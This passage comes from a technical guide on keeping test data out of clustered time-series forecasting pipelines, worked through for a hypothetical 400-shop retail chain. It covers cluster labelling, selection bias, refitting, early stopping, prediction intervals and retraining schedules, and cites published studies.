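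The chain could use both. It would compare candidates on past data, excluding any pretrained model too new to pass the date rule. If a newer model looked promising, the chain could store that model's forecasts every Sunday night alongside those of the current system, and compare the two sets after 26 weeks.

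## Assigning series to clusters and choosing how many

Sorting 400 shops into clusters requires 400 small choices, one label per shop, and the larger choice of how many clusters to have. Under the working rule, the chain must be able to compute every label at the forecast origin. Some clustering methods compare features of the series, such as trend and variability, while others compare how well different models forecast each series.

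### Clustering on features

*Forecasting Across Time Series Databases using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bandara, Bergmeir and Smyl, 2017) describes each series with 18 numbers, including its mean, its variance and the strength of its trend and seasonality. A program called Snob groups series with similar numbers, and a separate LSTM network is trained on each group. On 111 series of daily UK cash machine withdrawals from one forecasting competition, the average percentage error was 21.6 with grouping and 23.4 with a single network for all series. On 72 monthly series from another competition, the errors were 10.53 and 10.69, a difference that was not statistically significant.

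Snob also chooses the number of clusters. It looks for the grouping that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the clusters and each series given its cluster. An extra cluster lengthens the first description and shortens the second, so at some point adding clusters no longer reduces the total. The calculation doesn't use forecast errors, so it can't select a number of clusters just because it happened to forecast well in one period.

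Bandara and colleagues do not specify which period the clustering features cover. They followed the competitions' rules, with the test values withheld, so the cluster labels were probably computed without test data. The labels may draw on the last part of the known data, which the team reserved for validation, but that would not bias the test score.

Suppose the chain instead computes each shop's trend from all 156 weeks. A shop whose sales were flat until week 130 and then grew quickly is now grouped with shops that have been growing for years. That cluster's model was fitted only to training data, in which such shops keep growing, so it forecasts growth for this shop too. The test data leak into the forecast only through the shop's cluster label.

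Ahmadi, Zareipour and Leung (2025), in *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting*, argue that the clustering method should suit the forecasting model. They forecast electricity demand in Alberta. For models that multiply their inputs by learnt weights, such as linear regression, they fit a local model to each series and cluster the series on the coefficients. For decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods, which average past target values, they compare the series directly, giving more weight to the inputs that matter most in a pooled model. Either way, the labels depend on fitted models. While the chain is comparing options, it would have to fit those models to weeks 1 to 104 only, or later sales would affect the labels.

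The simplest feature-based method is a baseline in Ma and colleagues' traffic study. It groups series by their means and standard deviations using k-means, an algorithm that repeatedly moves each series to the group with the nearest average. They specify that both statistics come from training data.

### Clustering on forecast error

Two shops with the same trend and variability can still need different forecasting models. Error-based clustering therefore gives shop $i$ the label

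$$c_i = \arg\min_k L_i(k)$$

where $L_i(k)$ is the average loss (the chosen measure of error) of cluster model $k$ on shop $i$ over some period. If that is the training period, a flexible model will have a low loss on the shops it has already learnt from, so shops tend to stay in the cluster where they started. A separate validation period avoids this. Both López-Oriona and colleagues and Ma and colleagues specify that their labels come from data before the test period.

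Using the test period to assign cluster labels would be one of the worst leaks in the pipeline. Suppose seven cluster models are equally good for every shop, with a true loss of 1.00. The loss measured for one shop over half a year varies around this value with a standard deviation of 0.20. By the expected-minimum formula, the lowest of the seven measured losses averages $1.00 - 0.20 \times 1.35 = 0.73$ if the measurement errors are independent, and about 0.91 if their correlation is 0.9. The chain would report an improvement of 9 to 27% even though the clusters do not improve the forecasts.

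More shops don't help, because every shop's winning loss is too low by the same expected amount. The average over 400 shops is just a more precise estimate of the wrong number. If the chain instead picks one model for all the shops, it averages the losses first and takes the minimum afterwards, when most of the noise has gone. The table shows the expected apparent loss when the true loss is 1.00 and the shops' measurement errors are independent of each other:

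| Shops | One choice per shop, models independent | One choice per shop, models correlated at 0.9 | One choice for all, models independent | One choice for all, models correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 25 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 400 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Choosing once for all shops allows seven possible outcomes, while choosing separately for each of 400 shops allows $7^{400}$, a number with 339 digits.

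Correlation between the shops' measurement errors limits how far adding shops can reduce the bias of the single choice. If the errors of any two shops have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the average cannot fall below $0.20 \times \sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.063$, however many shops the chain has. With seven independent models, the bias then stays above 0.08.

The same problem arises when forecasters choose among standard methods. *Aggregate selection, individual selection, and cluster selection*, a study of 645 yearly series from the M3 competition, attributes the poor results of choosing a method for each series to overfitting. It cites the M4 competition, where ETS, a program that picks a version of exponential smoothing for each series, did worse than damped exponential smoothing, one of the versions it can pick. The study also cites contrary evidence from Fildes and Petropoulos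 (2015), who found that individual choices work best within particular kinds of series, such as trended ones, or when the same methods keep outperforming the others over time. In those cases, the real differences between methods are probably large compared with the noise. Choosing one method per cluster is a compromise, and the study found that it can beat choosing one for all series.

When the labels come from validation data, the test score does not have this bias. The useless clusters above would then average 1.00 on the test data, the same as the pooled model.

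### Choosing the number of clusters by test error

In the algorithm of López-Oriona and colleagues, which alternates between fitting one model per cluster and moving each series to its best model, the objective is the sum of all the validation losses:

$$J = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\sum_{i \in C_k} L_i(k)$$

Here $C_k$ is the set of series in cluster $k$. Unlike the objective in ordinary k-means, $J$ can rise from one step to the next, because the refitted models minimise the training error rather than $J$. The algorithm may even cycle through the same partitions. The paper therefore suggests stopping after a set number of rounds without improvement and keeping the best partition found so far. Its simulations also started from five random partitions and kept the one with the lowest $J$.

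In most of those simulations, the validation period overlapped with the training period. The paper treats this as acceptable for linear models but not for complex ones, which can fit the training data perfectly and still forecast badly. When the periods were separated, agreement between the clusters and the true groups fell from 0.98 to 0.83 on simulated data with three groups of 20 series, each 100 steps long. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

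López-Oriona and colleagues warn that $J$ divided by the number of series probably understates the error on future data, because the algorithm has searched for the partition that minimises $J$. The warning is right, but the simulation they cite as confirmation is weak evidence for it. By the fourth round, the validation error averaged 0.82 and the test error 1.21, but the gap was proportionally just as large in the first round (1.35 against 1.98), when the clusters were still random, so selection can't explain it. A likelier reason is that the validation errors came from data the models had been fitted to, while the test forecasts reached up to 24 steps ahead.

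Having set aside a test period for this reason, they then use it to make a choice. They run the algorithm for a grid of cluster numbers $K$ and numbers of lags $l$, and keep the pair with the lowest test error. On real data the grid had seven values of $K$, from 1 to 10, each combined with several values of $l$. The results they report are the test errors of the winning pairs. Two of them are below, measured as MASE, which divides the forecast error by the average error of a naive forecast on past data:

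| Method | M1 yearly (181 series) | M3 quarterly (756 series) |
|---|---|---|
| Error-based clusters, best pair | 2.131 | 0.761 |
| Feature-based clusters, best pair | 2.187 | 0.794 |
| Random clusters, best pair | 2.231 | 0.812 |
| One pooled model | 2.231 | 0.812 |
| Local models | 2.310 | 0.992 |

The local models had no such grid. A program chose their settings from earlier data, and each dataset has a single result for them. The comparison with the pooled model is also biased toward clustering, because the grid includes $K = 1$ and the best pair therefore cannot do worse than one cluster. On the yearly tourism series, for instance, the best pair is slightly ahead of the pooled model (2.260 against 2.269), although the paper concludes that clustering does not improve accuracy there.

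The bias is probably modest, because the labels came from earlier data and the test period was used only to choose among a few dozen pairs. This bias is unlikely to explain the 23% gap between error-based clusters and local models on the quarterly series. The feature-based method also had its own grid, so the error-based clusters' lead of 3 to 4% over it is a fairer comparison. Leads of about 1% or less, as on the tourism data, could easily be luck.

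In one simulation, López-Oriona and colleagues chose the numbers of clusters and lags on four observations and measured the error on the next four. The procedure found the true pair, three clusters and four lags, in 37% of runs. In 92% of runs it chose four lags and three to six clusters, and the pairs with four to six clusters forecast about as well as the true pair. Separating the observations this way would also have prevented this leakage in the results on real data, but it would have required five more observations per series. All these figures come from the 2023 preprint, and the procedure may differ in the journal version, published in *Knowledge-Based Systems* in 2025.

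### Choosing it by validation loss

Ma and colleagues keep the test period out of both choices. For each candidate number of clusters, their procedure runs as follows:

1. Fit a pooled model to the training data of all series.
2. Divide the series into $K$ clusters at random and fit a model to the training data of each cluster. A penalty keeps each cluster model's parameters close to those of the pooled model.
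3. Alternate between moving each series to the model with the lowest validation loss and refitting the cluster models, as López-Oriona and colleagues do, until no series changes cluster or the number of rounds reaches a limit.
4. Apply the fallback rule to each cluster.

They do this from five random starts for each $K$ and choose the start and the $K$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde L_i + \gamma\,\frac{K}{N}$$

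where $\tilde L_i$ is the validation loss of series $i$ after the fallback, $N$ is the number of series and $\gamma = 0.05$. The losses are Huber losses, which grow with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so a few extreme values have less influence on the labels.

The second term discourages using too many clusters. Some such correction is necessary because validation loss tends to fall as $K$ rises, even if the extra clusters don't improve the forecasts. For example, with equally good models correlated at 0.9 and the earlier standard deviation of 0.20, the apparent loss is 0.96 with two clusters, 0.91 with seven and 0.90 with ten.

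The PEMS-BAY dataset contains traffic speeds from 325 sensors around San Francisco, measured every five minutes. Each of its 180 complete days counts as one series with 325 components. The procedure chose seven clusters. The table shows how much lower the mean squared test error was than that of the pooled model, for each clustering method with its own chosen $K$:

| Clusters | $K$ | 5 minutes ahead | 15 minutes ahead | 30 minutes ahead | Days sent back to pooled model |
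|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5 | 7.0% | 7.4% | 7.7% | 20% |
| Means and standard deviations | 9 | 13.1% | 14.3% | 18.5% | 39% |
| Validation loss | 7 | 18.1% | 19.2% | 23.8% | 0% |

Even random clusters gained about 7%, so part of the improvement probably comes from the additional fitting rather than the grouping. Clustering on two simple numbers produced most of the remaining improvement, and error-based clustering added about five percentage points.

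The choice of seven was close. After the penalty, the validation score (multiplied by 100) was 4.08 for seven clusters and 4.09 for three, while the unpenalised scores for seven clusters varied between random starts with a standard deviation of 0.08. Ma and colleagues report that moderate changes in $\gamma$ led to similar choices. But by their published scores, raising $\gamma$ from 0.05 to 0.06 would have selected three clusters on this dataset, with test gains of 12 to 17% instead of 18 to 24%. Seven, the number chosen on the validation data, also had the lowest test error of all the numbers they tried.

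Judging the cluster models on the same data used to assign the series can prevent the fallback to the pooled model from ever triggering. Suppose all seven cluster models are truly 5% worse than the pooled model, with losses of 1.05 against 1.00. Assigning each shop to the model that happened to do best on that data lowers the cluster models' apparent loss to $1.05 - 0.09 = 0.96$, so they seem to beat the pooled model and every shop stays on its cluster model.

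On PEMS-BAY, the fallback rejected no error-based clusters for any $K$ from two to eight, but under feature-based clustering it returned 37 to 71% of days to the pooled model. Ma and colleagues interpret this as evidence that their clusters suit specialised models. Reusing the data would produce the same pattern, but here the test results support their interpretation, since the seven cluster models beat the pooled model on 84 to 92% of days.

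The chain could split its validation period, assigning shops to clusters by their errors in weeks 105 to 117 and using weeks 118 to 130 to judge the fallback and choose the number of clusters. Each part would have ten forecast origins, after dropping the three whose targets fall in both parts. The labels would be less reliable, because the standard deviation of a shop's measured loss rises from 0.20 to about 0.28 if the weeks are independent. But a cluster model that is 5% worse would look 5% worse on average, so the fallback could work as intended.

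The fallback also compares losses only one step ahead, and dividing the validation period would not fix this. On PEMS-SF, a second traffic dataset, all three clusters in a three-cluster, error-based grouping passed the fallback check. Their test error was 8.7% lower than the pooled model's ten minutes ahead but 11.7% higher an hour ahead. This did not affect the main result, because the procedure chose seven clusters, but it contradicts the claim that the rule prevents worse performance on new data. A chain that needs forecasts for four weeks should compare losses over all four weeks when applying the fallback.

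Each series is one day, split by hour into training, validation and test data, in that order. Tuesday morning is therefore training data even though it comes after Monday evening, which is test data. Splitting all the series at a single date would prevent this calendar leakage. The training means used for scaling and gap filling also include data from later days.

In another respect the split is stricter than real use, because the models learn only from the earlier part of each day, whereas a traffic operator would have complete records of earlier evenings. Both problems affect the pooled model and the cluster models, so their effects may partly cancel in the comparison. The gain might still change if the data were split by date, with whole later days as the test set.

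Ma and colleagues ran every method under the same protocol and did not run a leaky version, such as one that assigns days to clusters by test loss. The 18 to 24% therefore estimates what clustering gains over one pooled model, not how much a leak would have added. In the example with seven equally good models, test-based labels alone produced apparent gains of 9 to 27%, so the size of a reported gain doesn't show whether its labels were free of leakage.

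### Testing whether the clusters differ

After the test, the chain may want to know which shops benefit from cluster models. If it groups shops by their average loss difference between the finished system and the pooled model, it can't use the same losses to test whether the groups differ. The groups were formed to differ on those losses, so the test will nearly always find a difference.

Suppose the true difference is zero for all 400 shops, and the measured differences are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $s$. K-means with two clusters splits them near the middle. The upper half then averages about $0.8s$ and the lower half about $-0.8s$, a gap of $1.6s$. A test that treats the two groups of 200 as fixed in advance calculates a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/200} = 0.1s$. The gap is therefore 16 standard errors wide, even though the shops' measured differences vary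 only by chance.

Akgün, Pirotte and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters*, measured how estimating clusters affects a test of equal forecast accuracy, using simulations with 80 series and 20 to 200 time steps. The two forecasters were equally accurate on every series, so a test at the 5% level should have found a difference in about 5% of runs. The test that treated estimated clusters as known found one in 82 to 100% of runs, and more often with longer series. With clusters fixed in advance, the test found one in 4.6 to 6.1% of runs.

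Their remedy is to compare the observed gap only with gaps that would have led to the same clusters. The program takes the data and moves two cluster averages together or apart, step by step along a line, recording the set $\mathcal{T}$ of distances at which k-means still returns the same clusters. For a single loss difference per series and period, the p-value is

$$p = \Pr\left(|Z| \ge d \;\middle|\; |Z| \in \mathcal{T}\right)$$

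where $d$ is the observed distance in standard errors and $Z$ is a standard normal variable. A distance of 16 is no longer surprising if k-means would have produced these clusters only at distances above 15. The method allows for errors that are correlated over time and between series, as forecast errors usually are. To test whether the forecasters are equally accurate in every cluster, Akgün and colleagues combine these p-values with a test of overall accuracy. The combined test had false-positive rates of 4.1 to 6.4%.

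A simpler remedy is to form the clusters on an early part of the losses and test on the rest. When the first 20% was used for clustering, with a short gap before the test portion, the false-positive rate was 4.0 to 7.4%. This version was also better at detecting real differences. In the hardest setting, where better forecasts in some clusters offset worse ones in others, it detected the largest simulated difference in every run with 200 time steps. The combined test detected it in 48% of runs, or 92% with a less noisy estimate of the correlations.

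Splitting the data by time fails when the forecasters' relative accuracy changes. In a simulation, two forecasters were equally accurate on average over the whole period, but the better one became the worse one halfway through. A test that formed clusters on the first half and compared the forecasters on the second reported a difference in up to 95% of runs. The difference was real in the second half, but the question was about the whole period.

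Akgün and colleagues also compared a simple autoregression with 13 other methods of forecasting exchange rates, using 86 currencies and 238 months. The naive test detected differences for all 13, including four whose overall accuracy did not differ significantly from the autoregression's. The corrected test detected differences for almost exactly the same methods as a test of overall accuracy, so most of the apparent cluster effects were differences in overall accuracy. One exception was the forecast that the exchange rate will not change. It was slightly better than the autoregression for 68 currencies, including the euro and the yen, but much worse for small groups of managed or steadily depreciating currencies, such as Nicaragua's.

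The chain can avoid this difficulty by testing clusters it froze at week 130. It assigned those labels without using test losses, so an ordinary test that allows for correlated errors is valid. The chain needs the special methods only for groups it discovers in the test results.

### Assigning a new series

A shop that opens after the models are finished has no cluster label. Ma and colleagues propose forecasting the first stretch of the new series with the pooled model and every cluster model, and using whichever has the lowest loss. The models need no refitting. This avoids leakage as long as the weeks used to choose the model are not also used to calculate the reported error. Otherwise the reported error for each new shop is the lowest of eight losses, which brings back the full per-series bias.

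With twelve weeks of input and four of target, a new shop needs 16 weeks of sales before the chain can score one complete forecast. A cluster label based on a few weeks is also unreliable. Suppose two models have true losses of 1.00 and 1.10 for the shop, with measurement errors correlated at 0.9. If each error has a standard deviation of 0.20 with half a year of losses, the worse model scores better 13% of the time. With a quarter as much data, the standard deviation doubles if the weeks are independent, and the worse model scores better 29% of the time. The chain could keep a new shop on the pooled model until a cluster model does better by a clear margin.

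Feature-based labels can take even longer. The program that Bandara and colleagues used needs two full seasonal cycles to compute its features, so they could not cluster the shortest monthly series and trained a separate network for them. The chain could assign a provisional label using facts it knows on opening day, such as floor area or whether the shop is in a city centre.

Ma and colleagues report no experiment with new series. The chain could run one by leaving 40 of its 400 shops out of all fitting and clustering, and treating them as if they had opened in week 105. Models fitted to the other 360 shops up to week 104 would forecast sales for the 40 shops from the end of weeks 116 to 126, and the chain would use the forecast errors to assign those shops their cluster labels. It would freeze the labels at week 130 and score the forecasts for the 40 shops on weeks 131 to 156.

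## Refitting the chosen models and running the test

By the end of week 130, the chain has chosen its clusters, settings and fallbacks, but the chosen models have been fitted only on weeks 1 to 104. Without a refit, their training data would end 26 weeks before the first test forecast and 48 weeks before the last. The chain therefore refits them on weeks 1 to 130.

Refitting on the validation weeks is not leakage, because the chain has all sales up to week 130 when it makes the first test forecast. Those weeks had to stay out of the training data only while the chain was comparing options on them, since a model looks too good on weeks it has learnt from. For any tuned model, Sauer and colleagues likewise describe choosing the settings first and then retraining with them on all the development data.

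The extra data help some models more than others. For a linear model with $p$ coefficients and $n$ training windows, the expected squared error on new data is roughly

$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{p}{n}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and the windows are treated as independent. A local model with twelve lags and an intercept has 13 coefficients. Going from 89 windows to 115 lowers its error by about 3%. A pooled linear model already has 35,600 windows, so its $p/n$ is close to zero before the refit, and any gain must come from the data being newer. An analyst who expects little gain can skip the refit and test the old models, which is equally clean.

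### What changes and what stays fixed

The last three steps of Ma and colleagues' algorithm separate model selection from fitting. The program first uses validation data to decide which clusters fall back to the pooled model, and fixes that decision. It then refits the pooled model on training and validation data, and after that the cluster models, using the pooled model as their reference. Finally, it forecasts the test period once, using the pooled model for the clusters that fall back to it and the cluster models for the rest.

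Refitting leaves the number of clusters, the labels and the hyperparameters unchanged. The pooled model has to be refitted first because a penalty pulls each cluster model towards it. The cluster models also share the pooled network's input and output layers, so a new pooled model makes the old cluster models unusable.

Scaling statistics can be kept from the training data or recalculated at the refit. The algorithm of Ma and colleagues calculates them on training data at the start and lists no recalculation at the refit. Recalculating them on weeks 1 to 130 is equally free of leakage and suits a shop whose sales level has changed, but it can indirectly alter a frozen choice. For example, if a jump in sales raises the standard deviation, a ridge penalty applied in scaled units becomes stronger than the one originally selected.

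The number of windows can also change the effect of a penalty. If the program adds the penalty to the sum of squared errors, the best strength does not depend on the number of windows, so the chain can keep the same setting. If the program averages the errors instead, going from 89 to 115 windows makes the same setting 29% stronger relative to the data, so the chain should multiply it by 89/115. Such conversions should be decided before the refit, along with the settings.

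### Early stopping without a validation set

Early stopping requires held-out data, but once the network trains on weeks 1 to 130, only the test period is left. Many programs still take a validation set as input at this point. If the analyst supplies weeks 131 to 156, the program keeps the weights from the epoch with the lowest test error, which leaks test data into the model.

Supplying weeks 105 to 130 avoids leakage but doesn't work either. The network is now training on those weeks, so its error on them can keep falling while it overfits.

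The usual solution is to reuse the number of epochs found earlier. In *Deep Learning*, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) recommend training a new network on all the data for the duration that early stopping found best. They say there is no good way of knowing whether to match the number of passes through the data or the number of parameter updates.

Keeping the same number of epochs in the refit can give a very different amount of training from keeping the same number of updates. Suppose the chain trained on weeks 1 to 92, used weeks 93 to 104 to choose the number of epochs, and found that 20 was best. Those 92 weeks give 30,800 windows, or 308 updates per epoch if each update uses 100 windows. The refit has 46,000 windows, or 460 updates per epoch. Training for 20 epochs would therefore take 9,200 updates instead of 6,160, and keeping to 6,160 updates would mean stopping after about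 13 epochs. Either option is free of leakage if the chain chooses it before running the test.

*Which Past Matters?* (Chalvatzis, 2026) forecasts the returns of up to 1,000 American stocks over the next 5 to 120 minutes, using a small Transformer trained anew each month. For January 2025, Chalvatzis trained one version on May to October 2024 and used November and December to find the best epoch. Chalvatzis then trained a new network on all eight months for that number of epochs, with recalculated scaling statistics, and kept it fixed throughout January.

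Chalvatzis refitted twelve versions for each of 22 test months, making 264 refits. The refits ran for one to twelve epochs, with a median of four. For a four-epoch refit, matching the number of updates would have meant training for three epochs on the longer data. Chalvatzis did not try this, so the study cannot show which rule gives better forecasts.

The choice of best epoch is also noisy. Three of the twelve versions used the median of the best epochs from three separate two-month blocks. Their final networks trained for at most nine epochs, compared with a maximum of twelve for the corresponding one-block versions, but the search took about three times as many epochs.

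The chain could instead repeat the search for the number of epochs just before the refit, training on weeks 1 to 118 and using weeks 119 to 130 to decide when to stop. It would then train a new network on all 130 weeks for that number of epochs. The number could change, but the rule for finding it would stay fixed.

### Prediction intervals after the refit

The chain may want a range for each forecast, such as one that contains the actual sales 80% of the time. The probabilistic version of Ma and colleagues' network forecasts a low value $q_\ell$, a median $m$ and a high value $q_u$. An optional step then stretches the range by a factor $s$, chosen separately for each horizon:

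$$\left[\,m - s\,(m-q_\ell),\;\; m + s\,(q_u-m)\,\right]$$

The program picks the factor $s$ that gives the ranges of a model fitted only to training data the desired coverage on validation data. The algorithm does not recalibrate $s$ after the refit, so the refitted model uses a correction chosen for the earlier model. The factor may still be close, but 80% coverage is not guaranteed.

Recalculating it on weeks 105 to 130 after the refit would be worse, because the new model was fitted to those weeks. For a linear model, the average squared error is about $\sigma^2(1-p/n)$ on its own training data and $\sigma^2(1+p/n)$ on new data. With $p=13$ coefficients and $n=115$ windows, the typical training error is about 11% smaller than the typical error on new data. If the errors are normally distributed, a range based on the training error and meant to cover 80% of new values covers about 75%.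 The difference is negligible for a pooled linear model but could be large for a network that has partly memorised its training data.

One way to avoid this is to hold back some weeks of data. Conformal prediction takes a fitted model's errors on the held-out data and sets the width of the range so that it would have contained the desired share of them. *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) used this method with validation sets at least twice as long as the forecast horizon. For daily Walmart sales, the horizon was 28 days and the validation set was four times as long. Removing series that were too short for this reduced the collection from 30,490 to 28,298.

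If the chain held back weeks 119 to 130, its final model would miss the latest twelve weeks of data. It can instead test the refitting process on earlier data. It fits the chosen system to weeks 1 to 104 and collects errors from weeks 105 to 117, then refits on weeks 1 to 117 and collects errors from weeks 118 to 130. All these errors come from weeks that were not used to fit the model being tested, and the final refit can still use all 130 weeks. The errors may be slightly too small, because the chain chose the system partly on its results in those same weeks.

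### Scores before and after the refit

Sauer and colleagues define prediction error for one model fitted to one data set. By that definition, the winning validation error describes the earlier model that was replaced during refitting. Selection bias also makes that error too low, and it was measured on January to June, while the test covers July to December. A gap between a validation error of 0.95 and a test error of 1.00 is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a leak or a failed refit.

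The chain can check beforehand whether refitting tends to help, although it cannot score the refitted model on weeks 105 to 130. It fits the system to weeks 1 to 78, refits it on weeks 1 to 104, and compares the two versions on weeks 105 to 130. The first version is then 26 weeks out of date, just as an unrefitted model would be at the start of the test. The chain can therefore use validation data to decide whether to refit, as it does for its other choices.

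Suppose the cluster models do worse than the pooled model on the test. If the analyst then drops the clusters and reports the new score, they have used weeks 131 to 156 to choose the system, so those weeks have become validation data.

Testing a second system only after the first gives a bad result removes little of the bias from reporting the better result. If two systems have the same true error, and their measured errors include independent noise with standard deviation $s$, an analyst who always tests both and reports the lower measured error understates the true error by $0.56s$ on average. An analyst who tests the second only when the first's measured error is above the true error, and then reports the lower of the two, still understates it by $0.48s$ on average.

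The chain may well deploy the pooled model after such a test, since that may be the best use of what it knows. It should then report the original score and wait for weeks 157 to 182 to get a clean score for the replacement. A programming fault, such as forecasts shifted by one week, is a reason to correct the program and run it again. The report should still include the scores from before and after the correction, because people look harder for faults when a score is bad.

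The same problem arises when a study compares several systems that are each free of leakage. None of the twelve versions in Chalvatzis used its test month, but the best version differed by forecast horizon. The study calls its choice of the best versions retrospective because it was made after the results for the whole test period were known.

### Updating, re-estimating and choosing again

A system that forecasts from 23 origins can use the new sales to update a model or to recalibrate it, a distinction Tashman (2000) draws in *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*. As Hewamalage and colleagues explain the terms, updating means giving the same fitted model the newest values as inputs, while recalibrating means estimating its parameters again. The chain's test only updates the models, so it needs one refit. Re-estimating the parameters every week would take 23 refits, and doing so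 every four weeks would take six.

According to Hewamalage and colleagues, exponential smoothing programs usually re-estimate their parameters at each forecast origin, whereas machine-learning models mostly take in new inputs and retrain only occasionally. Even without retraining, a recurrent network has to process the whole series again to rebuild its internal memory when new data arrive. A comparison should give each method the retraining schedule it would have in use. Otherwise, one may win only because it retrains more often.

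The chain can also make its choices again during the test. If it reclusters after 13 weeks, at week 143, it trains on weeks 1 to 117, validates on weeks 118 to 143, and refits on weeks 1 to 143. As in nested validation, the chain can reuse weeks 131 to 143 once it has scored its forecasts for them.

Each forecast origin needs its own complete run, from gap filling to refitting. Clustering the shops once on the longest available history, then re-estimating only the parameters at each origin, leaks later data into earlier forecasts. If the labels come from week 152, a forecast made at week 130 depends on 22 weeks of later sales, even if its parameters were estimated only on data up to week 130. Using older labels with newer parameters does not cause this leakage, but the program should store each run's labels and models together. Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so cluster 3 in one run may contain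 the shops of cluster 5 in the next.

The reclustering schedule must also depend only on information available at each forecast origin. The analyst may decide before the test to recluster every 13 weeks, or whenever the average error of the last eight weeks exceeds a stated limit. The error-based rule can use test errors already known at the origin. But if the analyst sees that week 150 went badly and moves the reclustering to week 149, the schedule uses future information.

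### How often pooled models need retraining

Zanotti tested how much accuracy pooled models lose when they are not retrained. The test used the 28,298 daily Walmart series from the M5 competition and the VN1 competition's 15,053 weekly series from online sellers. Zanotti ran ten kinds of pooled model on the weekly data and eight of them on the daily data, over a test period of about one year. Retraining ranged from weekly to never, and models that were not retrained still received new sales as inputs.

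| | Walmart, daily | Online sellers, weekly |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 28 days | 13 weeks |
| Point forecasts with less retraining | almost unchanged | often slightly better |
| Forecast ranges with less retraining | gradually worse, by at most 5–6% | better up to about four weeks, then worse |
| Best interval, point forecasts | 3–4 weeks | 8–10 weeks |
| Best interval, forecast ranges | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

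Except for CatBoost, a tree-based method, the point forecasts were very stable, and any loss stayed below 5% even without retraining. Compared with weekly retraining, monthly retraining often cut computing time by 75%, and not retraining at all cut it by up to 90%. On the daily data, the savings for neural networks levelled off at about 50%.

The best intervals are less reliable than the other results, because Zanotti found them by comparing errors from the test year. A chain should choose its own interval on validation data. The Walmart experiment also has a mild leak, because some hyperparameters came from leading competition entries, whose developers had access to sales from most of that year. This probably lowered the errors at every interval by a similar amount, so it should have little effect on the comparison.

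A later study, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025), added the daily series from the M4 competition. It measured how much the forecast for a given date changes as the forecast origin moves forward, which matters to a planner who has already ordered stock. Retraining less often left the forecasts equally stable or made them more stable.

For the 400 shops, these results suggest that keeping the parameters fixed for 26 weeks reduces accuracy only slightly, as long as buying habits don't change abruptly. Zanotti notes that demand was stable in both retail collections. The experiments kept the hyperparameters fixed and used no clusters, so they provide no evidence on how often to retune the hyperparameters or recompute the clusters.

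### The complete procedure

The following version splits the validation period in two, so that the chain evaluates the fallback on weeks it did not use to determine the labels. TRAIN(shops, h, e, T) estimates fill values and scaling statistics on weeks 1 to T, then trains a new model with settings h for e epochs, using only windows whose targets end by week T. All errors are averages over the four-week horizon.

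```
 1  Write down the settings to try, the error measure and the refit schedule.
 2  Lock weeks 131-156.

CHOOSE
 3  For each combination of settings h:
 4      Train a pooled model on weeks 1-92.
        e <- the epoch with the lowest error on weeks 93-104
 5      pooled <- TRAIN(all shops, h, e, 104)
 6      score[h, 1] <- error of pooled on weeks 118-130
 7      For K = 2 to 7, from each of five random starts:
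 8          Repeat until no shop moves, or for 20 rounds:
 9              For each cluster k:
                    model[k] <- TRAIN(shops in k, h, e, 104)
10              Move each shop to the model with the lowest
                error for that shop on weeks 105-117.
11          For each cluster k:
                fallback[k] <- yes, if model[k] does no better
                than pooled on weeks 118-130
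12          score[h, K, start] <- error on weeks 118-130,
            after applying the fallbacks
13  Keep the combination with the lowest score.
14  Set the interval widths from its errors on weeks 118-130.
15  FREEZE h, e, K, the labels, the fallbacks and the widths.

REFIT
16  pooled* <- TRAIN(all shops, h, e, 130)
17  For each cluster k without a fallback:
        model*[k] <- TRAIN(shops in k, h, e, 130)
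18  FREEZE all parameters and scaling statistics.

    TEST, ONCE
19  For t = 130 to 152:
20      Read the inputs from the sales file as it stood in week t.
21      Forecast weeks t+1 to t+4 for every shop, using model*[k],
        or pooled* if K = 1 or the shop's cluster has a fallback.
22  Compare the forecasts with the final sales figures.
    Report the average of the 36,800 errors.
```

If the program runs out of rounds at step 8, it should train the cluster models once more on the final labels before it evaluates the fallbacks. The next table lists the weeks that may influence each quantity.

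| Quantity | Weeks it may use | When the chain freezes it |
|---|---|---|
| List of options, error measure, schedule | none of the scores | before step 3 |
| Number of epochs | 1–92 to train, 93–104 to choose | before the refit |
| Cluster labels | 1–104 to train, 105–117 to assign | before the refit |
| Fallbacks | 1–104 to train, 118–130 to judge | before the refit |
| Hyperparameters and number of clusters | 1–104 to train, 105–117 for the labels, 118–130 to choose | before the refit |
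| Interval widths | errors from 118–130 | before the refit |
| Scaling statistics and fill values | 1–104 while choosing, 1–130 for the test | after the refit |
| Model parameters | 1–104 while choosing, 1–130 for the test | after the refit |
| Inputs of a test forecast | up to its origin $t$ | never, as they move with the origin |
| Test score | 131–156 | after one calculation |

### The model that goes into use

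After the test, the chain has 26 more weeks of data to use. It can keep its frozen choices and refit the models on weeks 1 to 156, which gives 141 windows per shop instead of 115. Or it can run the whole procedure again with every boundary moved forward by 26 weeks, so the old test period becomes the validation period. Both are legitimate, as long as nobody reports the new model's error on weeks 131 to 156 as a test score.

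The second option repeats the tested chain of steps, so the score applies to it more directly, although it may result in a different number of clusters. With the first option, the choices are already half a year old when the model goes into use.

In both cases, the test score is for a model that the chain no longer uses, and no data are left to test the new one. Sauer and colleagues describe this trade-off between building the model on all the data and holding some back to evaluate it. If sales keep behaving as before, the new model should do about as well as the tested one, or slightly better because it has more data. However, the score covers July to December, including Christmas, while the new model starts forecasting in January.

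A score free of leakage can still be far from later performance, as the stock forecasts show. Chalvatzis averaged the forecasts of all twelve versions, refitted every month, and measured the rank correlation between the five-minute forecasts and the actual returns, after removing market-wide movements. The correlation was 0.037 in the first half of 2025, 0.003 in the second half, and 0.010 in 2026 up to 20 October.

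## Checking a pipeline for leaks

A single wrong line of code can cause leakage even when the pipeline's design is correct. Surveys of published papers and public code have found many such errors.

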